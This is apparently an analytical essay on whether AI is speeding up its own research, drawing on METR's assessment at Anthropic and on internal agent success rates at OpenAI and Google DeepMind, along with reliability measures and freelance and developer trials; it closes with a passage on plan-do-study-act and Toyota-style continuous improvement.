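The supply of tasks that software can check is already the most important limit on growth. According to Newsroom America's account of METR's November results, reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier, while Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above" it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to estimate a doubling time for them. Software also can't check the choice of a research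 direction, which makes it harder for AI systems that do AI research to produce the next S-curve in the chain.

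## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI systems already do much of the routine work of AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 the model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. If better AI makes AI research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress could speed up even if computing power and budgets grow no faster than before. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic reserves the term for AI that designs and develops its own successor without people, which Claude can't yet do. Others use it whenever AI helps substantially with AI research.

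Whether AI speeds up its own development matters for the second premise, that growth will continue. AI developers are also a favourable test case for the claim about organisations, because they apply their product to their own process and constantly measure the results. Ordinary firms have bottlenecks that AI developers don't.

### Three links in the loop

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three links. First, a higher ECI score gives a developer more research labour, because AI can do more of the work or do it better. Second, more labour increases effective research effort, but experiments also need computing power, so ten times the labour may produce far less than ten times the effort. Third, more effort produces a model with a higher ECI score, and the loop starts again.

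Anthropic's figures give some idea of the first link. The company tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The typical engineer at Anthropic also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

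AI is weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5. This is evidence of improvement between models, but not that Mythos Preview has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

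### How strong the loop has to be

A simple equation shows when such a loop would run away. Let A be capability in a unit that can sensibly double, such as effective computing power. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to A^λ, and that the effort needed for each further doubling grows in proportion to A^β. Then

growth rate of A = c·A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ measures how strongly capability adds to research effort, which covers the first two links. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, which weakens the third link, and c sets the initial pace. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one. In this table, the first doubling takes a year.

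| λ − β | Each doubling takes | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 41% longer than the last | 11 years | 75 years | Slower than exponential |
| 0 | as long as the last | 5 years | 10 years | Exponential |
| 0.5 | 29% less time than the last | 2.8 years | 3.3 years | Superexponential |

The equation in the last row reaches infinity after 3.4 years, so growth that followed it would have to slow before then. The ECI rises by roughly equal steps when effective computing power grows by equal factors, so the three rows plotted on it would look like a flattening curve, a straight line and a steepening curve.

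The equation assumes that a developer's staff and computing power stay the same, but in practice both have been growing. Suppose that they alone make research effort grow at a rate h. If λ is smaller than β, the growth rate of A eventually settles at

h / (β − λ)

Without help from AI, λ is zero and the growth rate is h/β. AI's help therefore multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − λ/β). If λ is a fifth of β, progress is 25% faster, and if λ is half of β, it is twice as fast. So AI could double the pace of its own development, and sustain that pace as long as the other inputs kept growing, without causing runaway growth. To show that λ exceeds β, researchers would need to see the pace keep rising while staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

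### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far of AI's effect on its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), where R&D stands for research and development. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. A METR team equal to two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

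METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Much of the published evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |
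| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would be misleading.

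A late start could also explain part of the doubling. Progress across the industry sped up in 2024, but Anthropic's models followed only in late 2025. METR's baseline for Anthropic may therefore cover a period before the company fully benefited from a change that had already sped up its competitors. METR itself warns that Anthropic's comparatively slow past growth could have raised the estimate, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

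METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the size of that share. METR found that AI could not yet make major advances in the core of model training without people's help, although researchers reported "signs of life".

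Staff estimates of their own productivity are weak evidence. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By October, estimates in informal polls on the company's chat system reached 12 times. METR gave these polls little weight because people had answered without much thought. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, and noted that METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

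Data on unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Adding recent internal models made that explanation hard to believe and raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times. The result surprised some well-informed people, including the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

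Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could accelerate other developers. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

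Anthropic's position changed over the autumn. In August, it said in the public version of a report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated from the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets that threshold at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, and the company meets it by either observing or expecting that doubled pace. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and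 concludes from METR's findings that the company had already met it.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

A month before METR's assessment, Google DeepMind had found no comparable change in its own progress, reporting "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It had combined the results of 123 models on 92 benchmarks into an index, which had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and more organisational investment.

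The company's second finding was that AI was automating parts of its research and development, with people still involved. The news site Decrypt reported in October that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Writing code is only part of the work, so automating most of the coding does not necessarily make the whole process much faster. If coding took 40% of a project's time and AI made it instantaneous, the project would finish only 1.7 times as fast.

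About seven weeks later, the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more enthusiastic. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article defines the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve their successors, a much less demanding definition than Anthropic's.

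Kavukcuoglu's remark can be true even if the index has kept rising in a straight line. When ideas get harder to find, a developer needs increasing research effort to keep the same pace, and AI may supply some of that effort. The remark also came later than the index, and AI's contribution may have grown in between. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, so the remark is weaker evidence than the index on whether progress has sped up.

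METR and Google DeepMind measured different companies with different indexes over different periods, so their results don't contradict each other. METR's data include unreleased Anthropic models up to October 2026, and its baseline is a slow period for Anthropic. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers lies between Google DeepMind's steady trend and the figure for Anthropic alone.

The public evidence is also mixed. Epoch AI's index showed no second acceleration in the record-setting models released up to June 2026. The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss may be partly due to a backlog clearing. METR's time horizons for public models were doubling every 3.6 months in November, close to their pace since 2024. AI has therefore probably sped up development at one leading company, but it is not yet clear that it has done so across the industry.

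### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment and has not seen the removed evidence.

The first step is to separate the contribution of algorithms from that of training compute. Effective computing power is the product of the two, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Training compute did not start to grow faster, so algorithms must account for the whole speed-up. If training compute accounted for a third of the old growth, algorithms must now improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total. If it accounted for half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

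The second step separates labour from the computing power that researchers need for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so research effort is the square root of the product of labour and computing power. Getting two to three times the effort from the same computing power then takes four to nine times the labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which makes a one-off boost fade quickly. Suppose that without AI, growth in staff and computing power doubles research effort every year, which is just enough to keep progress steady. If AI doubles that effort once and adds nothing further, the pace doubles at first, but in the model above half of the extra speed is gone after about seven months. For the speed-up to last a year, AI's help must keep growing. Cotra therefore puts today's labour uplift at perhaps 10 times, as if every researcher at Anthropic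 had ten days to work for each day that passes.

If the uplift keeps growing as models improve, the acceleration compounds. Cotra says a naive extrapolation then implies superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR was not confident about this, and Anthropic removed the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

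The figure of 10 depends heavily on the assumptions. If labour counted for 70% of research effort instead of half, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times the labour rather than 6.3 times. Cotra notes that the estimate agrees surprisingly well with the 12-fold uplift that Anthropic staff report, but METR had given those reports little weight. The estimate also assumes the doubling, so it can't confirm it. If Anthropic's true speed-up is 1.3 times, and partly due to other causes, AI needs to have helped its researchers far less.

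### Davidson's update on each link

Davidson thinks METR's findings mean full automation of AI research will probably come sooner, but asks separately whether progress would then keep accelerating. A developer could automate all its research and get a large, lasting speed-up without progress continuing to accelerate, as the equation allows.

On the first link, Davidson now believes that better models add much more research labour than expected. Labour seems to have grown greatly while the ECI rose only about as much as it ordinarily would in two years. The labour estimate relies on the same kind of inference as Cotra's figure, because nobody has measured labour uplift well.

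The second link is only slightly stronger than Davidson had thought. Progress at Anthropic sped up even though the computing power it used for training did not grow faster. This counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without extra computing power, but it doesn't rule out a more moderate view. Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace. Algorithms that give large gains only in very big training runs could limit progress in a similar way.

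The third link also looks a little stronger, because some of the extra progress in late 2025 seems to have come from improvements being easier to find. Davidson points out that doubts about AI's role don't remove the need to update. If progress really has sped up and AI did not supply the extra labour, the same research effort must be producing more than before, unless Anthropic's hiring or its computing power for experiments also grew much faster. A runaway becomes somewhat more likely whether AI supplied the labour or research effort became more productive. The remaining objection is that progress may not have sped up, and METR's range of estimates, which goes down to 1.1, allows some doubt.

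Davidson concludes that the evidence for continued acceleration is real but not overwhelming, and that "it could still go either way".

### Friction and diminishing returns

Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI to become central to AI development without setting off runaway improvement. Runaway improvement requires that models can keep improving themselves, that each generation brings bigger gains than the last, and that the loop loses no efficiency. Lambert thinks friction undermines all three conditions. More work gets lost or repeated as a developer adds agents and computing power, and the systems become harder to improve as they grow more complex.

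Lambert's most specific reason is that the research AI can automate differs from what the best researchers do. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's loss on a test set, whereas those researchers make many ideas work together in one model without spoiling its other abilities. Lambert estimates that, in the training that follows pretraining, more than 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1% to 3% of performance.

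An experiment by Anthropic supports both sides. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and scored them by how much of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models the size of those Anthropic sells, which is the kind of friction Lambert describes.

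In response to doubts about AI's judgement, Anthropic argues that most progress doesn't need brilliant ideas. Developers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Anthropic says Claude is already good at this. Even if people keep choosing every research direction, each of them can steer far more work. This is a good argument for a large speed-up, but it doesn't show that the speed-up will keep growing. Anthropic notes that people may become the bottleneck if they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. It also considers a levelling-off possible but unlikely.

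In March 2026, before most of the speed-up that METR measured, Lambert expected progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. A straight line on the ECI would support that view, although time horizons would then still be growing exponentially.

Writing in September, Naam (2026) accepted in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that AI was helping to improve itself, but estimated that this feedback loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away. The main reasons are that each further gain takes exponentially more resources and that Naam saw no sign of acceleration in the data. On this view, a developer may need better AI just to keep up its present pace.

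METR's results, published less than six weeks later, are the best evidence against the claim about acceleration, but they are weaker evidence against the claim about the threshold. If the strength of the loop corresponds to λ/β in the equation above, Naam's estimate implies a value between 10% and 20%, which would make progress 11% to 25% faster in the long run. If the whole of METR's speed-up were a settled effect of AI, λ/β would be 50%, with a range from 23% for a speed-up of 1.3 times to 67% for one of 3 times. If AI caused only 80% of the smallest speed-up, λ/β would be 19%, which is within Naam's range.

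All these values are below the 100% at which the loop would sustain itself, but they assume that the pace of progress has settled, and one year of faster progress is too short to tell whether it has. If the pace is still rising, the loop could be stronger than these values suggest. METR could check by repeating its measurement at Anthropic in a year, provided that growth in staff and computing power does not speed up in the meantime. A pace still about twice the old one would suggest a loop that amplifies other inputs. A pace four times the old one would be hard to explain unless the loop was getting stronger.

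## From test scores to performance on real work

The third premise of the claim about organisations is that progress on tests carries over to real work. OpenAI's accounts of its own research show how much of that progress can fail to carry over. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in October, its agents completed only 35% of researchers' four- to eight-hour tasks without human intervention, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

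The two statements are compatible, because the first is about capability and the second is closer to reliability. A model is capable of a task if it can do it in a test, perhaps only on some attempts. It is reliable if it does the task nearly every time. It is useful if its work is worth the effort of checking it.

### What checking costs

Suppose a task takes a person t hours, an agent succeeds at it with probability p, and checking the agent's work takes v hours. If the check catches every failure, and the person then does the failed tasks from scratch, the agent saves on average

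hours saved = p·t − v

The agent is therefore worth using only if its success rate is higher than v/t, the checking time divided by the task time. The price of the agent would also reduce the saving. This table shows the minutes saved on a three-hour task.

| Time needed for checking | 23% success | 46% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 26 | 68 | 147 |
| 30 minutes | 11 | 53 | 132 |
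| 60 minutes | −19 | 23 | 102 |
| 90 minutes | −49 | −7 | 72 |

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% makes the agent almost five times as useful if checking its work takes 30 minutes, but only reduces the loss if checking takes 90 minutes. So as capability rises steadily, usefulness can jump or not appear at all, depending on how long it takes to recognise good work. The cost of any failures the check misses also reduces the agent's usefulness, and a single wrong payment can cost more than the agent saves in a month.

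### Agents at work inside OpenAI

The 23% and 46% in the table come from OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026). They are OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents completed delegated research tasks of two to four hours without help in March and October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated success rate rose from 13% to 35% over the same period.

OpenAI had explained in September how it judged success. An AI agent read the records of researchers' sessions, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task, and decided whether the task had succeeded. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was unclear, which probably overstates the success rate if those sessions went worse than the others. For example, if a third of sessions were unclear and agents succeeded in 20% of those, a measured success rate of 46% would fall to about 37% across all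 sessions. The September report also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks, so the success rate would be much lower if it counted only unassisted work.

The rise from 23% to 46% may not be entirely due to better models. The Rundown AI points out that researchers changed what they delegated, and may have become better at choosing tasks that suit agents. But OpenAI said in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would make the agents' improvement look smaller than it was.

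Use of the agents grew much faster than their success rate. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of agent output a day, at list prices, in mid-August and $2,400 by October. Each day, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. Researchers contributed code faster, and in August each active experimenter ran more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, and that the amount of code is hard to interpret.

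Demand for human help may be a better measure of how useful agents are. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help researchers fix broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that took over the questions. Researchers evidently found that asking an agent was good enough, and they can easily see whether an experiment runs again.

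OpenAI expects its overall pace of research to rise by less than these figures. A new idea improves a model only if the design, code, tests and final training run all succeed. As some steps get faster, the steps that agents do badly take up a growing share of researchers' time. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents wrote. In the interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said people had come up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra.

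Results also varied widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks in inference code, the software that runs finished models. An average success rate for "research tasks" would be a poor guide to either.

### The gap between tests and work at 80% reliability

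*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) presents the strongest challenge to the third premise so far. It compares time horizons based on benchmarks with horizons calculated from data inside OpenAI and Google. For the benchmark figure, Naam extrapolates to convert a model's ECI score into a METR-style horizon. At 80% success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

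Naam blames the way researchers build benchmarks. They need tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, so they end up with clear-cut ones that leave out the messiness of ordinary work. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts did.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If three and six hours stand for the two groups of tasks, METR's formula gives these horizons:

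| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, so they could easily be wrong by a factor of two. But they are consistent with Naam's claim that agents at OpenAI are 80% reliable only on tasks that take minutes, and that this limit has hardly moved. Agents remained unreliable at short tasks but became much better at long ones. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months.

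One of the three objections Naam records is that the ECI may not be the best measure for the comparison. This matters for the larger ratios but not much for the smaller ones. METR itself measured a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours in November, and its 80% horizons are usually between a quarter and a sixth of its 50% ones. That gives an 80% horizon of 4.5 to 7 hours, which is 22 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, without using the ECI. The 26.7 hours in Naam's comparison is several times what METR's own results support at 80%, so the ratios of 133 and 177 are mostly a result of the conversion overshooting.

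Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses hardly any data from Anthropic, and criticises the company for not publishing figures as detailed as OpenAI's. The Rundown AI notes Anthropic's report that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1% six months earlier. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rate. But Anthropic's lead would explain a 33-fold gap only if the company were five doublings ahead of OpenAI, or a year and a half at METR's current pace. No public comparison of their models suggests a lead of that size.

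The objection about impossible tasks is much better. Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can do, but a researcher may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist or to use data that somebody has deleted. If 15% of requests are impossible, the agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. If its 80% horizon on possible tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon, its 94% horizon is a twenty-fifth, so the impossible tasks shorten the measured 80% horizon fivefold. If 20% of requests are impossible, the agent would need to succeed at all the others to reach 80%, and it has no 80% horizon.

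The two sets of hours may also refer to different people. METR times professionals who don't know the project, and Kwa and colleagues found that contractors like these took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to resolve issues in METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their code well, a 12-minute task at OpenAI could take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. Together with the impossible tasks, this could explain most of the gap even if the agents work equally well.

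That would defend METR's measurements, but it would not help a firm much, because a firm's staff also know their own systems and send impossible requests. An employer who reads "27 hours" and expects an agent to replace three days of an experienced employee's work will be disappointed, whatever the reason for the gap.

### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they handle the same task, and this matters a great deal in a process. Suppose that one agent always handles 70% of customer complaints correctly and always fails at the rest, while another has a 70% chance of handling any complaint correctly. If each complaint arrives five times, the first agent handles 70% of them correctly every time, and the second only 17%. Staff can learn which complaints to keep from the first agent, but they have to check everything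 the second one does.

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this and other parts of reliability separately. They borrowed from safety engineering, where a single average is rarely enough, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness, whether it copes with a reworded request or a tool that fails
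- predictability, whether its stated confidence matches its success
- safety, whether its failures stay minor

A study published in February 2026 tested 14 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of customer service. Newer models were clearly more accurate than older ones, but only slightly more reliable. The study doesn't cover models released since then, and two benchmarks are a narrow base for a general conclusion. Its result fits OpenAI's later figures, in which the 50% horizon grew and the 80% horizon barely changed.

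### Freelance projects and research judgement

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers work that is closer to what firms buy. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The freelancers took almost 29 hours per project on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its result with the freelancer's. The score is the share of projects for which a reasonable client would find the agent's work at least as good.

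In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5%. Many agents delivered incomplete work or files that wouldn't open. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

This is the best evidence for the third premise, because the judges are people and the work is varied. It also counts against the idea that AI improves quickly only where a program can check the answer. But the projects resemble a benchmark in some ways, because the client's brief is complete, the agent doesn't need to ask anyone questions, and the judges have a finished example for comparison. A client who hired Fable 5.2 for all 240 projects would also get worse work than a freelancer's on almost 60% of them, and wouldn't know in advance which ones.

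Models did worse on METR's judgement tasks, which are parts of AI research that no program can mark. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed useful, although METR rates the newest models as just above its bar for this task. Newsroom America reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish. Progress on them therefore looks slow partly because AI is improving slowly at them and partly because data is lacking.

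Single models show the same contrast. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. On a more open-ended research task, it chose the wrong measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR (2026) found the later Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

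### Two trials with software developers

Success rates don't show whether people get their work done faster. METR tested this in early 2025 with a randomised trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had known for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

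The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they had taken 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). They had accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they had spent time reading, testing and discarding the rest. The trial is out of date as a measurement of AI, because the best models at the time had a horizon of about an hour. It still shows that people can misjudge how much time AI saves them, which matters when interpreting surveys. In OpenAI's November survey, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. That shows how highly researchers value the agents, but it doesn't measure how much time the agents save.

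METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals included zero.

METR thought these estimates were probably too low, because the developers who gained most from AI had become hard to study. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI saves 10% of the time on five tasks and 60% on another five of the same length, the average saving is 35%. If developers hold back three of the tasks on which AI saves 60%, the measured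 average falls to 24%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Developers who ran several agents at once could no longer say how long a single task had taken.

The second trial therefore supports a change of direction since early 2025, but gives little idea of how large the change is. METR has looked for other methods, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. This avoids the problem of people who won't work without AI, but requires estimating how long the work would have taken without it.

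### Where outcomes can be checked

We can compare the pace of these measures using the odds of success, which grow by a constant factor when capability rises steadily. On METR's suite, if horizons double every 3.6 months and the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, the odds of success on a task of fixed length double about every four months.

| Measure | Change in success rate | Period | Odds double about every |
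|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best reported score | 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 months | 2.7 months |
| OpenAI, tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% to 35% | 7 months | 3.8 months |
| OpenAI, tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% to 46% | 7 months | 4.6 months |

Each row has only two data points, and the tasks at OpenAI changed between them. Still, average success on long, well-described real tasks seems to be rising about as fast as success on tests, from a much lower level. Reliability at 80% and above is improving slowly, and judgement about what to work on is too, as far as anyone can measure it. The third premise therefore holds for the pace of improvement in average success on well-described tasks, but has little support for reliability or judgement.

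Much of this pattern arises because some work has outcomes that are easy to check. Developers can train models most intensively on work that software can grade, and test designers tend to measure the same work because they also need a way to grade it. Quick checking also makes an imperfect agent useful, because it keeps v small in the formula for hours saved.

Ease of checking doesn't fully explain where AI makes progress. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly even though humans judge the work. OpenAI's agents still fail at most complex inference code, although engineers can test whether such code runs correctly and fast. Mathematics also takes effort to check. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October, with machine-checkable versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI, it revised fourteen manuscripts the next day and withdrew three others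 after a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it.

The effort needed to check agents' work often varies more between a firm's processes than the agents' success rates do. A program can compare an invoice with an order in seconds, so an agent that gets 80% of invoices right is useful if the program catches the other 20%. A new sales strategy may take a year to evaluate. An agent with the same success rate would be much harder to use there, because the firm would have carried out the bad strategies before it could identify them.

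## What continuous improvement is, and what would make it organic

Continuous improvement means making many small changes to a process, testing each one and keeping those that help. Manufacturers have done this for decades without AI. Their experience bears on the last three premises of the claim about organisations, which concern what a firm does with a better model.

### One turn of the cycle

In 1939 the statistician Walter Shewhart divided mass production into specification, production and inspection, and joined the three steps into a circle. Moen and Norman (2010), in *Circling Back*, explain that Shewhart saw them as the steps of science: form a hypothesis, run an experiment, test the hypothesis. W. Edwards Deming, who had edited Shewhart's lectures, taught a four-step version in Japan in 1950. Japanese executives then turned it into plan-do-check-act:

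- Plan: define the problem and propose a cause and a remedy.
- Do: try the remedy.
- Check: evaluate the results.
- Act: make the remedy standard if it worked, or plan again if it didn't.

Deming rejected the plan-do-check-act version, though people often credit it to him. In a 1990 letter, he called it a "corruption" of plan-do-study-act, and elsewhere he objected that "check" can mean "hold back". In 1991, Moen and two co-authors added that the plan should include a prediction. A team that only sees that a change worked doesn't know why, so it can't tell whether the change will work under other conditions.

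Toyota takes the prediction seriously. Spear and Bowen (1999), in *Decoding the DNA of the Toyota Production System*, describe a factory team that hoped to cut the time for switching a machine between parts from 15 minutes to five, but reached seven and a half. Hajime Ohba, who ran Toyota's support centre for suppliers, asked why they had missed the goal. The team blamed technical difficulties, but Ohba wanted them to see that they had chosen five minutes without predicting what their specific changes would achieve. As a result, they couldn't tell from the outcome which of their assumptions was wrong.

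In factories run this way, workers design and test changes to their own jobs, and their supervisor teaches them how. Bigger changes need someone with wider responsibility. For example, at a mattress factory of Aisin Seiki, a Toyota group company, the plant manager led the move from three production lines to two.

The length of a cycle varies greatly. *Evolving quality improvement support strategies to improve Plan–Do–Study–Act cycle fidelity* (McNicholas, Lennox and colleagues, 2019) covers 39 healthcare teams in London that recorded 421 cycles in projects of 18 months each. That averages about one cycle every seven weeks per team, if each team ran its cycles one after another. The first six teams recorded about five cycles each, while the last 17, which had better training and support, recorded about 15 each.

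Only seven of these 421 cycles met all six of the researchers' criteria for following the method properly, and only 12% of the fully documented tests included an explicit prediction. *Can quality improvement improve the quality of care?* (Knudsen, Laursen and colleagues, 2019) found similar problems in 120 published healthcare projects. Almost all (98%) reported an improvement, but only 27% had set a numerical target and reached it. Ten of the 72 projects with adequate records had tried their change on a small scale first.

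AI can shorten parts of a turn. The Lean Competency System judges that it already strengthens planning and checking a great deal, and is beginning to help with the other two steps. But even if AI planned a change and analysed the results within an hour, a hospital team would still have to wait for enough patients to go through the new procedure.

### Standard work and kaizen

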